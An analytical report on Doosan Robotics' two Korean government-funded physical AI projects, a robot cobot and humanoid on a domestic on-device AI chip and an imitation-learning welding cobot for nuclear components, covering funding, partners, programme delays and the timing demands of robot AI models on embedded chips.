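# Doosan Robotics' two government projects for physical AI in manufacturing

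## What Doosan Robotics was awarded

Doosan Robotics is a South Korean manufacturer of collaborative robots (cobots), which are robot arms that can share a workspace with people and are usually slower and lighter than conventional industrial robots. Its robots typically stack boxes on pallets and load machine tools. The company dates from 2015 and belongs to the Doosan Group, an industrial conglomerate that also includes Doosan Enerbility, a maker of nuclear power plant components. Doosan Robotics sells in 45 countries. In September 2025 it had about 80 researchers, roughly 40% of its staff, at a new research centre in Seongnam, south of Seoul.

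On 6 October 2026 Doosan Robotics announced that two of its proposals had been selected as national research projects under programmes of the industry ministry and its funding agency, the Korea Evaluation Institute of Industrial Technology (KEIT). One, called the robot-chip project in this report, is to produce cobots and an industrial humanoid that run their AI on a Korean chip inside the machine. In the other, the welding project, cobots are to learn from skilled welders how to weld nuclear plant components. The projects have a combined budget of about 98.9 billion won (some 74 million US dollars), of which the state pays about 68.1 billion.

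Both projects involve physical AI, meaning AI that perceives its surroundings and controls a machine acting in them. An ordinary industrial robot repeats a programmed path quickly and precisely, but somebody has to change the program if the workpiece's position or shape changes. A robot with physical AI finds the workpiece with cameras and other sensors and adapts its movement. The technology chief of a rival, HD Hyundai Robotics, explained the difference this way at a forum covered in 세계일보's *단순 반복 동작 넘어 스스로 판단까지… 현장 판 바꾼다* (2026).

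The Korean news stories of 6 October share whole phrases and list the same targets, so they probably draw on a single press release from Doosan Robotics. The figures below are therefore the company's own account of its plans.

### The robot-chip project

The fullest account is *두산로보틱스, 피지컬 AI 국책과제 2건 수주…총 989억원 규모* (고, 2026), in the business daily Herald Business. It gives the project's aim as a robot that perceives, decides and controls its own movements without an external PC or a cloud server. Engineers call this on-device AI. The K-On-Device programme, the ministry's 2026 to 2030 scheme for Korean AI chips inside products, funds the project.

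The planned chip is a system on chip (SoC), a single piece of silicon that combines several kinds of processor. One part is a neural processing unit (NPU), which specialises in the arithmetic of neural networks. It uses signals from cameras, touch sensors, force and torque sensors and microphones to compute the robot's next action. Another part handles communication and real-time control, converting that action into joint movements. Each joint motor must receive its next command at fixed, very short intervals, because a late command can make the arm jerk or stop. Many robots use separate computers, connected by a cable, for these two jobs.

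In HuffPost Korea, 박 (2026), in *두산로보틱스 국산 반도체 탑재한 피지컬 AI 만든다*, names two advantages of running the AI inside the robot. The robot does not have to wait for a distant server, and its data does not leave the machine. The company hopes this will open up nuclear, defence and biopharmaceutical sites, where worries about delay and leaks have held automation back. In The Korea Herald, Byun (2026), in *Doosan to lead W98.9b AI robotics projects*, writes more strongly that the company aims to "eliminate latency and security risks".

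Moving the computation into the robot removes the network delay but does not eliminate delay entirely, because the NPU still needs time to compute, and a small chip may need more time than a large server. Security is a better argument against the cloud than against a PC, since an industrial PC next to the robot, with no internet connection, keeps the data on site just as well. The case against the PC is more about cost, space and the delay between the two machines.

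Doosan Robotics is already developing on-device AI, which runs a trained network inside the machine. It is building its software platform, Agentic Robot OS, around NVIDIA's simulation tools and Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, and NVIDIA lists on-device inference among the platform's functions. The project would change where the chip comes from and combine AI and motor control on a single chip.

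Four machines are to carry it. Three are cobots with payloads of 5, 10 and 20 kilograms. Payload is the heaviest load an arm can handle, including its gripper or tool. For comparison, the two-armed robot that HD Hyundai Robotics showed in October 2026 has a payload of 7 kilograms per arm and a working radius of 630 millimetres (Kim, 2026, *HD Hyundai Robotics to Take Part in 2026 Future Innovation Technology Expo*). The fourth machine is a two-armed industrial humanoid that can travel sideways or diagonally without turning first. This ability is typical of a base on special wheels, and no reporter mentions legs.

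The project lasts 54 months. Before any sale, the robots have to complete a 72-hour non-stop trial and obtain international safety certification. Doosan Robotics then wants to sell them from 2031 as standard catalogue products rather than one-off trial machines. The project would end in April 2031 if counted from the announcement, or at the end of 2030, together with the K-On-Device programme, if it started in July 2026. Either way, a launch in early 2031 would have to follow the research almost immediately.

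### The welding project

The second award comes from a different scheme, the ministry's robot industry technology programme, and runs for 45 months. It covers welding as difficult as that needed for nuclear components.

The robot first views the workpiece through a camera and corrects its position to match. It then generates a path for the welding torch using imitation learning, in which engineers record skilled welders at work and train a model to reproduce their movements. The path includes weaving, which *두산로보틱스, 1000억원 국책과제 2건 수주* (진, 2026) explains as swinging the torch from side to side to keep the weld's width and quality even.

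The plan also includes a digital twin. 정's story about military robots, *현대로템, 말로 조종하는 무인로봇 개발 나선다*, defines the term as a virtual copy of real equipment or its surroundings, which engineers use to test performance and safety in advance. For welding, the obvious use is to test a path on a model of the joint before the torch touches an expensive component.

Doosan Robotics has set four numerical targets:

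- The robot's welding path should agree with a skilled welder's to at least 95%.
- The path error should stay within ±3 millimetres.
- The robot should weld joints of five or more layers automatically. Thick parts have deep joints, which welders fill with one layer of metal on top of another.
- Working time should fall by at least 50%.

Some reports change the meaning of two of these targets. Byun turns the first into a "95 percent motion match rate", but the Korean wording covers only the path, and a welder's motion also includes the torch's speed and angle. 박 presents ±3 millimetres as the standard of nationally accredited test institutes, as though an official rule prescribed the figure. 고 and 진 mention an accredited institute in brackets after the number, which more likely means that such an institute will do the measuring. The announcement leaves open how the 95% will be calculated and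 which working time the 50% is measured against. None of the four targets measures whether the finished weld is sound.

The first trials will take place at Doosan Enerbility's nuclear centre. They will cover tack welding (small temporary welds that hold the parts in place), preheating the metal, and the welding itself. Once the system has nuclear quality certification, the company wants to take it into shipbuilding, plant construction and defence.

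박 describes the robot-chip project as base technology, the robot's "brain", and the welding project as its application in a difficult factory job. This is a fair description of the company's strategy, but it doesn't follow that the welding robots will run on the new chip. The projects have different chip companies as partners, and if both start at about the same time, the welding project will end nine months before the robot-chip project. No report mentions plans to transfer the chip from one project to the other.

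Park In-won, the company's president, gave labour as the reason for both projects. He argued that factories lack workers, that their skilled workers are ageing, and that adding more automation equipment will not solve this structural problem. He proposes a cobot that learns and reproduces even skilled workers' tacit knowledge, the physical know-how they cannot fully put into words. Even if skilled welders are running out, a recording of their torch movements may miss much of what they know, because welders also watch the molten metal and listen to the arc, and react to both.

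### Partners and their roles

The Korean government awards research projects of this kind to consortia. The lead institution leads the proposal, coordinates the work and answers to the funding agency for the result. Each joint research institution does part of the work. The demand company, which is meant to use the result, supplies requirements and test sites. When Doosan Robotics signed a memorandum on Korean on-device chips in May 2025, the other signatories included the ministry, KEIT and what it called "demand-side companies", among them LG Electronics (Doosan Robotics, 2025).

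고 and 진 give the following line-up. They name formal roles but not tasks, so the last column shows each organisation's general field.

| Organisation | Project | Formal role | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doosan Robotics | Both | Lead institution | Cobots |
| Mobilint | Robot-chip | Participant | NPU design |
| Aidin Robotics | Robot-chip | Participant | Force and touch sensors, robot hands |
| Saige | Both | Participant (robot-chip), joint research institution (welding) | AI for industrial inspection |
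| Korea Electronics Technology Institute | Robot-chip | Participant | Public research in electronics |
| Korea Institute of Industrial Technology | Robot-chip | Participant | Public research in manufacturing |
| Korea, Dongguk, Sejong and Yonsei universities | Robot-chip | Participants, through their industry cooperation foundations | Academic research |
| DeepX | Welding | Joint research institution | NPU design |
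| Changwon National University | Welding | Joint research institution, through its industry cooperation foundation | Academic research |
| Doosan Enerbility | Welding | Demand company | Nuclear components |

The list for the robot-chip project ends with the Korean equivalent of "and others", so it may be incomplete.

Mobilint will most probably design the NPU, although the announcement does not assign that work. Mobilint and DeepX are both fabless companies, which design chips and pay a foundry to make them. Byun writes that Doosan will develop the SoC. Doosan leads the project, but its own part is probably to specify the chip and program it. A year earlier, when Doosan Robotics agreed with the farm machinery maker Daedong to pursue state chip projects together, it described its contribution as standardising the performance, functions and interfaces of robot SoCs and writing AI algorithms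 and firmware (the low-level software that runs a device).

Aidin Robotics will probably supply the robots' touch-sensing technology. In November 2025, Doosan Robotics and Aidin agreed to combine Aidin's sensing and gripper technology with a two-armed Doosan humanoid, as Asia Business Daily reported in *Doosan Robotics and Aidin Robotics to Jointly Collaborate on "Physical AI Implementation"*. Kim reports that HD Hyundai Robotics bought a stake in Aidin in September 2026 and will work with it on force and touch sensors for HD Hyundai's own two-armed robot. Nothing suggests that this has disrupted the project, but Doosan Robotics now shares the supplier of a key component with a direct competitor that owns part of that supplier.

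Accounts of the demand side of the robot-chip project differ slightly. 진, writing for ZDNet Korea, counts two demand companies, including Doosan Robotics. 고 and 김, of the news agency Newspim, both describe a trial at two or more demand sites. These accounts can both be true, because a company may have several sites and "demand" can refer either to robot makers such as Doosan Robotics, which use the chip, or to factories, which use the robots.

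The announcement names no outside customer for either project. The second demand company for the robot-chip project is unnamed, and the welding project's demand company is Doosan Enerbility, a sister firm. Its willingness to host a trial is weaker evidence of a market than an unrelated manufacturer's would be, although a sister firm can be a demanding customer and Doosan Enerbility does have nuclear components to weld.

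### The money

The state provides 68.1 billion won of the 98.9 billion total, or 68.9%. The participants have to provide the other 30.8 billion. Byun writes that Doosan provides all of it, but the Korean reporters give only the total and the state's part. The two consortia include four other technology companies, so some of the 30.8 billion may well come from them.

No report breaks the sum down by project or by partner, so the 69% is an average, and the state may pay a higher share of one project than of the other. The robot-chip project probably gets the larger part of the sum, since it runs longer, has more participants and has to produce a chip. It is also unclear how much of the grant will go to Doosan Robotics. Comparing the whole 98.9 billion, or even the whole 68.1 billion, with the company's sales would overstate what it receives, because part of that money belongs to universities,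 public institutes and chip designers.

The awards are research grants, not revenue from selling robots, and the ministry has not ordered any machines. They are easily mistaken for orders because Korean business journalists habitually use *suju*, the word for winning an order, when a company secures a state research project. 고 and 진 both use it in their headlines, and 정 uses it in the same way for Hyundai Rotem's research projects. In translation, this usage can become a literal claim that the company won orders. Byun's "R&D deals" is still accurate, but the German investor page *Doosan Robotics Aktie* has "Staatsaufträge" (state orders) in its headline, although its text correctly describes two research projects.

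### The "first platform" wording

Byun's story opens by saying that Doosan Robotics won the two awards to build "South Korea's first physical AI manufacturing platform". This is the reporter's paraphrase, not a quotation from the company, and it does not appear in the Korean stories by 고, 진, 김 and 박. 고's story appeared about four hours earlier in Herald Business, which belongs to the same media group as the Korea Herald. It treats the awards as separate projects under separate programmes. The closest Korean statement is 박's remark that the projects matter as an attempt to integrate domestic AI chips, software and robot hardware. That remark is about where the parts come from and does not use the word "first".

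The only source for the wording is one sentence by one reporter. She may have based it on something the company told her, or she may have condensed two projects into one for readers abroad.

Taken literally, the claim does not hold up well. In September 2026, three weeks before Doosan's announcement, the Thai business news site bangkokbiznews described two regional Korean programmes for AI-run factories. The one in North Jeolla (Jeonbuk) works on smart factories and digital twins, while the one in South Gyeongsang has AI learn from the work of people and robots. The Jeonbuk programme had already completed a proof of concept in 2025, and its main phase was planned to start in April 2026, according to Jeonbuk National University's *Assemblyman Jeong Dong-young Reviews Preparation Status for Jeonbuk AX Main Project* (2026).

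The science ministry has its own two-year, 34 billion won project, led by LG Electronics. It is developing Korean AI models for robots, and its final stage includes tests in real factories and warehouses, OhmyNews' *피지컬 AI 국산화 본격 시동… LG전자 등 10개 산학연 참여* reported. AI-guided welding is already in use in Korea. At HD Hyundai's shipyard, robots that learned welding sequences in simulation use sensors to find the seam and decide where and how to weld it, 세계일보 reports.

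Doosan Robotics may become the first company to sell cobots with a Korean chip that handles both the AI and the motor control. Nobody made this narrower claim on 6 October, and it can't be tested until 2031 at the earliest.

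## Government records and studies of earlier subsidies

The state money for the robot-chip project comes from a programme that Doosan Robotics helped to plan. On 20 May 2025 the industry ministry launched K-On-Device and signed a memorandum with Hyundai Motor, LG Electronics, Doosan Robotics, Daedong and the aircraft maker Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI). KBS's *정부, LG·현대차·두산 등과 온디바이스 AI 반도체 개발 착수* (2025) reports that all five had taken part in the planning and were to join as demand companies. The ministry had picked cars, home appliances, machinery and robots, and defence as the four target industries, collected 193 requests for research topics and worked with experts to condense them into six projects. Doosan Robotics said it represented the machinery and robot industry and expected projects worth about 1 trillion won over five years.

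In April 2026, before the ministry called for proposals, Im Ki-taek, who directs system-chip research at the funding agency KEIT, named an AI accelerator for cobots as one of the programme's main fields. ZDNet Korea also quoted him as saying that the agency had planned the programme since 2024 and encouraged leading manufacturers to join. Planning this way makes sense, because a chip that no manufacturer has asked for will probably not sell. But the selection in October 2026 is less impressive than it sounds, because Doosan Robotics had helped to define the topic it won and no report mentions a rival bidder.

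### Delay and a smaller budget

The ministry planned to publish the call in January 2026, moved it to March, then missed that date without setting a new one. On 11 February the minister, Kim Jung-kwan, was still presenting a 1 trillion won programme that would start in March, according to SBS's *산업부, 온디바이스 AI반도체 공동개발 지원…5년간 1조 원 투자*. 전 (2026), in *K-온디바이스 AI 과제, 최종 컨소시엄 확정…모빌린트·하이퍼엑셀 '두각'*, attributes the delay to a budget dispute between ministries but does not name them or explain what they disagreed about. The science ministry was probably one of them, since Im said in April that the science and industry ministries had recently held their final review meeting and would settle the budget in May.

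On 2 June the industry ministry announced the result, a budget of 800.23 billion won for 2026 to 2030, which is a fifth less than planned. The state pays about 511.1 billion of it. 장 (2026) reported in *'K-온디바이스' 키울 국책사업 다음달 착수…예산 8000억원 규모* that the ministry intended to publish the call in June and start work in July. The consortia were not final until the end of August. If the robot-chip project's 54 months run from July 2026, the partners had lost about two of them by then.

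전 writes that the demand companies cover the remaining 289 billion won. This makes it more plausible that Doosan Robotics carries most of the private share of the robot-chip project, as the Korea Herald reported, although a second, unnamed demand company may contribute.

The state pays an average of 64% of costs in the K-On-Device programme, compared with 69% of the combined cost of Doosan Robotics' two projects. The state therefore pays more than the programme's average share for at least one of the two. If it pays the average share of the robot-chip project, it must be paying more than 69% of the welding project.

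The robot-chip project would account for less than an eighth of the programme's 800.2 billion won budget, even if it received the full 98.9 billion won, which includes welding. The ministry is putting about 90 billion won into chips for home appliances, also over 54 months, according to 김 (2026), in *'스스로 생각하는 냉장고·청소기' 만든다 …정부, 국산 칩에 900억 승부수*.

### Chip partners

Each demand company needed a chip designer. 전 reported the final matches on 31 August 2026:

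| Demand company | Product | Chip companies |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Motor | Driver assistance and self-driving | LX Semicon (SoC), HyperAccel (NPU), Gaonchips |
| LG Electronics | Humanoid robot | Mobilint |
| Doosan Robotics | Industrial cobots | Mobilint |
| Daedong | Unmanned farm robots | Mobilint |
| LG Electronics | Home appliances (two projects) | Mobilint, HyperAccel |
| KAI | Defence | Gaonchips, Supergate |

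Gaonchips is a design house, a company that prepares a finished circuit design for production at a particular foundry.

Mobilint has four projects, more than any other chip company in the programme. An industry source told 전 that several designers had competed for the robot and appliance work and that all three robot makers preferred Mobilint. That is a stronger recommendation than a choice by Doosan Robotics alone. The three robot chips could also share much of their NPU design and software, which would lower the cost of each. But Mobilint is a start-up that must now serve three manufacturers at once, and a delay in a shared component would delay all the robot projects.

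### The roadmap of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 the ministry presented a roadmap for developing and verifying ten items by 2030. Eight are chips that could end up in products: one for self-driving cars, three for home appliances, and one each for cobots, humanoids, farm robots and drones. The other two are reusable circuit designs, one for advanced manufacturing processes and one for extreme environments. In June, Kyunghyang Shinmun had described the plan as ten chips, and the headline of 장 (2026), *K-온디바이스, 2030년까지 자율주행 AI칩 등 10종 개발*, also has ten.

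Doosan Robotics plans both cobots and a humanoid, but the roadmap has a separate chip for each. LG's consortium is responsible for the humanoid chip, so Doosan's humanoid will presumably run on the cobot chip. That seems workable because the humanoid's two arms will probably resemble cobot arms, but the chip would have to control two arms and a moving base instead of one arm.

A joint committee of officials and outside experts is to oversee the programme. The vice industry minister and Kim Jin-sang, president of Kyung Hee University, chair the committee. It will check progress and settle conflicts of interest between companies. It will also set the development plan at the start of each year, so the details of the robot-chip project could change before 2030.

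Much of the roadmap concerns prototypes. A fabless company can simulate its chip, but it can measure the real speed and power consumption only after a foundry has made one. To save money, companies often share a silicon wafer, called a multi-project wafer. Foundries schedule these production runs in advance, so a designer who misses one may wait months for the next. If the prototype has a fault, the designer has to correct it and book another run.

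Samsung Electronics' foundry division intends to collect the prototype requests for 2027 early and give them priority. *정부, 국산 AI반도체 개발 속도…삼성 2나노 공정 지원* (박, 2026) lists 21 runs: three at 2 nanometres, four at 4, three each at 5, 8 and 14, and five at 28. (The story's subheading gives 18, but the list adds up to 21, as 장 also reports.) Lower numbers mean newer processes, which usually make chips that are faster and use less power but are much more expensive. An industry source told 전 that Hyundai's chip will use the 5-nanometre process. The reports do not specify a process for the cobot chip.

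Samsung will fit the runs around its existing production schedule, so it is promising preference but may not reserve capacity. The offer still helps start-ups, which would be unlikely to get the same treatment from a large foundry on their own.

장 and 최 (2026), who covered the event for Newspim, use many of the same sentences and evidently follow the ministry's announcement. Neither gives a date for the first cobot chip. The ministry wants to start making an appliance chip more than a year earlier than planned, but for the other chips it promises only to move faster. A cobot chip that passed its tests in late 2030 would meet the roadmap's deadline but leave Doosan Robotics no time to test and certify its robots for a launch in early 2031.

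### The ministry's case

NVIDIA's graphics processors are the standard for server chips, so a newcomer has to replace them. The ministry argues that on-device chips have no dominant supplier and have to fit the product that contains them. This should give Korea an advantage, because it has both promising chip designers and large manufacturers to buy from them. The ministry also wants to reduce the supply risk for Korean manufacturers, which depend heavily on foreign AI chips.

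Korea's chip industry concentrates on memory and is weak in system chips, which process information instead of storing it. System chips make up roughly 60 to 70% of the world chip market, and Im put Korea's share of them at 2.3%. TrendForce's *South Korean Fabless Sector Hit by 2025 Losses* (2026) reports that 14 of 22 large listed Korean chip designers that had published results for 2025 made an operating loss, and attributes the losses to higher foundry costs and Chinese competition. These results don't indicate how Mobilint itself is doing, but they show why designers want state support and why a manufacturer might hesitate to rely on one of them for a part it will need for ten years.

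Doosan Robotics' use of NVIDIA's tools suggests that the argument about dominant suppliers is weaker for robots than for refrigerators. A developer who trains a robot in NVIDIA's simulator can run the result on NVIDIA's hardware with little extra work, whereas a Korean chip needs its own software tools and someone to adapt each model to it. NVIDIA may not dominate robot chips as it does data centres, but it is the main competitor Korean chipmakers face in supplying Doosan Robotics.

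The argument about fit is more convincing. General-purpose AI computers lack motor control designed for a Doosan arm, and a chip designer cannot easily guess what the arm needs. If Doosan's engineers specify the timing, connections and safety functions from the beginning, the result could suit a cobot better than a more powerful standard product.

The National Assembly Futures Institute, a research body funded by parliament, gives the ministry some support. In an April 2026 report, it criticized much about the government's AI investments but judged that physical AI has no established world leader yet and that Korea's manufacturing base could be an advantage, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 예산 10조원 돌파했지만…"반도체·인프라 편중 여전"* (2026).

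### Industry's doubts and the ministry's answers

Wang (2026) reported in *South Korea finalizes US$520 million on-device AI chip budget amid industry doubts* that the industry's main worry when the ministry announced the final budget was whether the chips would ever reach commercial products. Chip companies had raised the same problem with the minister in February, describing a gap between successful research and mass production and asking for help finding customers and running first trials.

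The gap exists because most of a chip's development cost arises before the first sale, so the cost per unit depends on how many the designer sells. If a chip cost 40 billion won to develop, that would be 40,000 won per unit across a million washing machines, but 4 million won per unit across 10,000 robots. A research grant can pay for the first chip, but it does not create the sales needed to pay for the next one. Cobots sell in far smaller numbers than cars or appliances, so the robot chips will probably need other uses, or a design shared between Doosan, LG and Daedong.

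The ministry has tried to address this by giving buyers responsibility. In K-On-Device, the demand companies also lead the projects. 장's November report calls them "innovative purchasers" who take part throughout development instead of waiting to buy a finished product. Lee Min-woo, the ministry's head of industrial growth, said at the November event that cooperation has to be proven through products that adopt the jointly developed technology.

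None of the measures in these reports requires a demand company to buy the chip. Doosan Robotics will have a strong reason to use it, having spent its own money and fitted the chip to its robots. But if NVIDIA's next robot computer is cheaper or faster, the company could complete the research project, meet its targets and still sell robots with NVIDIA's computer.

In May 2026 June Paik, the head of the chip company FuriosaAI, asked the government to help create demand. Cho Yong-beom, who runs the government's budget office, replied that the state would support an early market for Korean NPUs, according to OhmyNews' *향후 1~2년 '골든타임'... 정부, 국산 AI반도체 생태계에 재정 집중*. He also said his office would re-examine AI-related spending from scratch and remove small or merely customary programmes. Public purchases could help Mobilint earn money while it develops the robot chips. They would help the cobot chip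 less, because ministries and public agencies buy few industrial robot arms.

On 15 June the ministry formed a task force with KEIT, Samsung and suppliers of ready-made circuit designs, including Synopsys and Cadence, to find ways to support the purchase of licences for these designs. Eleven organisations signed the agreement. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that such licences are the largest item in a chip's development budget. By November the suppliers had agreed to flexible payment terms and a common package that several chip designers can use. The industry minister has also promised help beyond the research budget, with trials, mass production, finance and regulation. These measures may make up for some of the missing 200 billion won, but the ministry has not put a value on them.

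The lost time is harder to recover. An industry source told 전 that chip companies had kept engineers and development capacity free for months without knowing when the programme would begin, and that they now needed it to move quickly and provide practical help with commercialisation. Idle engineers are a serious expense for a loss-making chip designer. The delay also gave foreign suppliers most of a year to improve their products.

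### The robot programme behind the welding project

The Robot Industry Technology Development programme funds the welding project. 김 of Newspim gives the project's official title, which translates as "development of an intelligent welding solution based on cobots and AI". The announcement does not include the programme's size or funding rules.

K-On-Device is meant to get Korean chips into products, while the robot programme funds robot technology. The welding project can succeed without any new chip, and its chip partner, DeepX, already has a family of on-device AI chips called DX-M1. The delays at K-On-Device and the queue for Samsung's prototypes should therefore not hold up the welding work. The public has less to check the welding project against, however. K-On-Device has a public roadmap and a committee above the individual projects, whereas the only published targets for the welding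 project are in Doosan Robotics' own announcement.

### How large the awards are

김 (2026) reports in *정부, 내년 피지컬 AI 확 키운다…9천억→3조 1000억* that the government wants to spend 3.1 trillion won on physical AI in 2027, up from 0.9 trillion in 2026. Several ministries share the money. The table converts the main items into yearly amounts, assuming equal spending in each year of the multi-year projects.

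| Item | State money (billion won) | Period | Per year (billion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical AI programmes, proposal | 3,100 | 2027 | 3,100 |
| Trials at small and medium-sized manufacturers | 340 | Three years | 172.8 in 2027 |
| K-On-Device | 511.1 | 2026–2030 | About 100 |
| General AI models for robots | About 55 | 2027 | About 55 |
| LG-led world-model project | 34 | Two years | 17 |
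| Doosan Robotics' two awards | 68.1 | 45 and 54 months | 15–18 |

Doosan Robotics' consortia will receive about half a percent of the proposed physical AI budget for 2027. The awards are large for a company of its size, but they are too small a part of national policy to suggest that the government has chosen Doosan Robotics to lead Korean physical AI.

The 2027 figures were still proposals when President Lee Jae Myung presented the whole budget to parliament on 2 November. It included 21.3 trillion won for AI and semiconductors, nearly double the 2026 amount. His party's majority made approval likely, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*. The industry ministry's budget would rise 40.5% to 13.26 trillion won, and the ministry would receive 2.1 trillion won through a new special account for semiconductors, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's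 *Korea sets $15.6 billion budget for chips and AI initiatives in 2027*.

On 13 November the responsible committee postponed its vote on the ministry's budget. 세계일보 reported that the parties disagreed mainly about 1.5 trillion won for a chip cluster in the Honam region, which the opposition wanted to remove and the governing party wanted to raise to 6 trillion. K-On-Device was not among the disputed items in that report. But a multi-year programme needs money in every annual budget, so the planned sums for later years are less certain than the total suggests.

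The largest new item, the trials at smaller manufacturers, could lead to sales for Doosan Robotics. From 2027 the state would pay up to 70% of the cost of projects that bring physical AI into work that ordinary automation cannot handle, with a limit of 1 billion won over two years. The limit is 2.5 billion won for dangerous jobs, including work in what Koreans call root industries, which are basic manufacturing processes such as casting and welding. A small factory that cannot afford an AI welding robot at full price might buy one on these terms. Such sales would be weaker evidence of demand than full-price sales, because the customer would pay as little as 30% of the cost.

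The LG-led project addresses a different part of the same problem. LG Electronics and its partners, including Seoul National University, the technical university KAIST and the robot maker Robotis, plan to build a world model and use it to train a general control model for robots. A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change, so that a robot can practise in simulation before it acts in the real world. The partners plan four rounds of training and testing in two years, and aim to raise the robots' success rate at real tasks by at least 20 percentage points. OhmyNews reports that the best improvement so far is 14.5 points, by the research group OpenGVLab.

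LG's target has an advantage over Doosan Robotics' target for its welding path because it measures whether the robot completes the job. But a 20-point improvement is much easier to achieve from a success rate of 40% than from 75%, so the result will mean little without the starting value and the list of tasks.

The science ministry funds LG's models, and the industry ministry funds the chips that might run them. LG takes part in both programmes, but neither OhmyNews nor the reports on the roadmap mention a plan to make the models run on Mobilint's chips. The Futures Institute criticises this kind of division, arguing that spreading the AI budget over many ministries leads to duplication and waste.

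### Earlier state programmes

Earlier programmes for Korean processors also received less money than planned. In January 2015 the government settled on 9 billion won over three years for a Korean processor core for mobile devices, while the ministry had planned 25 billion won of state money. ETNews wrote at the time that the smaller budget would make it difficult to attract companies. There was already controversy over whether the research would lead to a product.

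A later programme, K-Cloud, was meant to replace NVIDIA's graphics processors in Korean data centres with domestic NPUs. Its budget fell from 940.5 billion to 403.1 billion won after a preliminary feasibility review, which large state projects undergo before funding. The Asia Business Daily's *"Replacing GPUs Is Not Easy"...57% Budget Cut for Domestic AI Semiconductor Project* attributes the cut to the performance and usefulness of Korean NPUs, which had fallen short of expectations. The reviewers also objected that the plan included no chips for training AI models.

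| Programme | Planned (billion won) | Final (billion won) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile processor core (state money) | 25 | 9 | 64% |
| K-Cloud | 940.5 | 403.1 | 57% |
| K-On-Device | About 1,000 | 800.2 | About 20% |

K-On-Device fared well by this standard. The objection about training chips hardly applies to it, because a robot only has to run a finished model, which its maker can train on servers elsewhere. The doubts about performance apply more directly, because Mobilint also has to show that a Korean NPU can do work for which customers now buy NVIDIA's products. However, a robot needs far less computing power than a data centre.

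The mobile processor is a more distant comparison because its developers wanted to replace the core design itself, in a market where nearly everyone used designs from the British company Arm. The ministry has since become more pragmatic, negotiating better licence terms with foreign design suppliers and announcing an "Arm School" in February 2026 to train Korean chip designers. A "Korean" chip in a Doosan robot may therefore contain much licensed foreign circuitry. Licensing makes the chip more likely to work on time, but it weakens the claim that the chip will free Korean manufacturers from foreign suppliers.

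According to the Futures Institute, companies installed subsidised equipment under a state smart-factory programme and then used it less than expected. The institute fears that AI spending will repeat this failure, because the government judges its success by inputs such as the number of processors bought or the floor area of data centres. This case is probably the closest to the welding project. A robot could pass its trial at Doosan Enerbility and then stand idle if welders find that setting it up takes longer than doing the job themselves. The share of production welds that the robot makes a year after the trial would show whether this had happened, but Doosan Robotics has announced no target for it.

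These cases show how state programmes can go wrong, but not how often they do, or how much a grant changes what a company achieves. To estimate that, economists compare companies that received grants with similar ones that did not, such as applicants who narrowly missed selection, and follow both groups for several years. The result can depend heavily on what they measure. Research spending rises almost automatically, because a company has to spend the grant on research and add its own share, so economists must check whether it spends more of its own money than it would have without the grant. Patents come next, but a company can patent technology that it never sells. Sales come last and depend on factors outside the grant, including prices, competitors and customers.

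Doosan Robotics would very likely have continued its on-device AI work on NVIDIA hardware without the awards. The grant most clearly affected the choice of chip, because the company would have had little reason to help develop a Korean one without state money. The effect on the welding project is harder to guess. Doosan Enerbility had its own interest in automating welding, so the two sister companies might have started a smaller project at their own expense.

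## Measurements of robot AI on built-in chips

The planned robot chip has two jobs with very different time limits. The neural network takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds to compute the robot's next movement, while the joint motors in a modern arm usually need a new command about every millisecond. Nobody can measure the Korean chip yet, but tests of robot models on existing hardware give a fair idea of how fast it has to be and which data sheet figures matter.

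### From camera image to motor command

Each cycle starts with sensor readings. Cameras typically deliver 24 to 60 images a second, while joint-angle and force sensors deliver readings much more often. An ordinary processor resizes the images and converts them into the format the neural network requires.

In a simple system, the network is a perception model that finds the workpiece and returns its position, and conventional software plans the movement. A vision-language-action model also does the planning. It takes camera images, joint positions and an instruction in plain language as input, and outputs the movement itself. Many recent models of this type have three parts. A vision encoder turns each image into a few hundred tokens, the units of data that language models process. A language model processes these tokens together with the instruction. Then a smaller network, the action expert,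 starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement in several passes (ten in the widely used model π0).

The result is a series of target positions for the arm, perhaps 20 for each second of movement. Control software checks them against the robot's limits on speed, force and reach, and fills in the points between them to get a smooth trajectory. To follow this trajectory, the motor control loop compares the measured joint angles with the planned ones in every cycle and corrects the current to the motors.

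If the network had to supply each motor command, an answer that took 50 milliseconds would miss about 50 deadlines. The network's computing time can also vary from one image to the next. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for 18 open robot models on two small computers. For models whose output length depended on the scene, computing time varied by 12 to 122% across 24 images from one task. Engineers run the motor loop separately from the network because the loop has to be on time in every cycle, and a fast average is not enough.

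To bridge the gap, the network predicts a block of movements at once, a method known as action chunking. In one test by Xu and colleagues, the model π0.5 predicted ten movements per call, which last half a second at 20 movements a second. The computation took 318 milliseconds without optimisation, so the next block could be ready before the arm finished the current one.

However, long blocks make the robot slower to react. An arm moving at 250 millimetres a second travels 125 millimetres in half a second. If somebody shifts the workpiece just after the camera takes its picture, the arm may travel that far on an outdated plan. A faster model lets the robot discard the rest of a block and replan after two or three movements. Functions that must react at once, such as stopping on contact, belong in the fast loop and should not depend on the network.

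Some designs also split the AI, running a large model a few times a second and a small action model more often. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, calculated that this would raise π0's rate on NVIDIA's Jetson Thor from 19 to about 28 blocks a second. *LiteVLA-H* (2026), a paper on drone guidance, reports measured times for a similar split on the older Jetson AGX Orin. Producing a single movement command took 51 milliseconds, and describing the scene in words took 150 to 165 milliseconds.

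Doosan Robotics plans to run the network and the motor loop on the same chip, where both may use the same memory. The motor program could then have to wait while the NPU reads a large model at full speed. Chip designers can prevent this by giving the motor program priority or its own small memory, but they have to plan for it from the beginning.

### Why operations per second can mislead

For robot models, how fast a chip can read its memory often matters more than its peak throughput in TOPS (trillions of operations per second), the figure manufacturers use to advertise AI chips.

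Here is an illustrative example. A model with 3 billion parameters, each stored at 8 bits (one byte), occupies 3 gigabytes. That is far too much for the small, fast memory inside the processor, so the chip has to fetch the parameters from separate memory chips. Suppose that every step requires reading all of them:

- With a memory bandwidth of 60 GB/s, the chip can manage at most 60 ÷ 3 = 20 steps a second.
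- With 270 GB/s, it can manage at most 270 ÷ 3 = 90.

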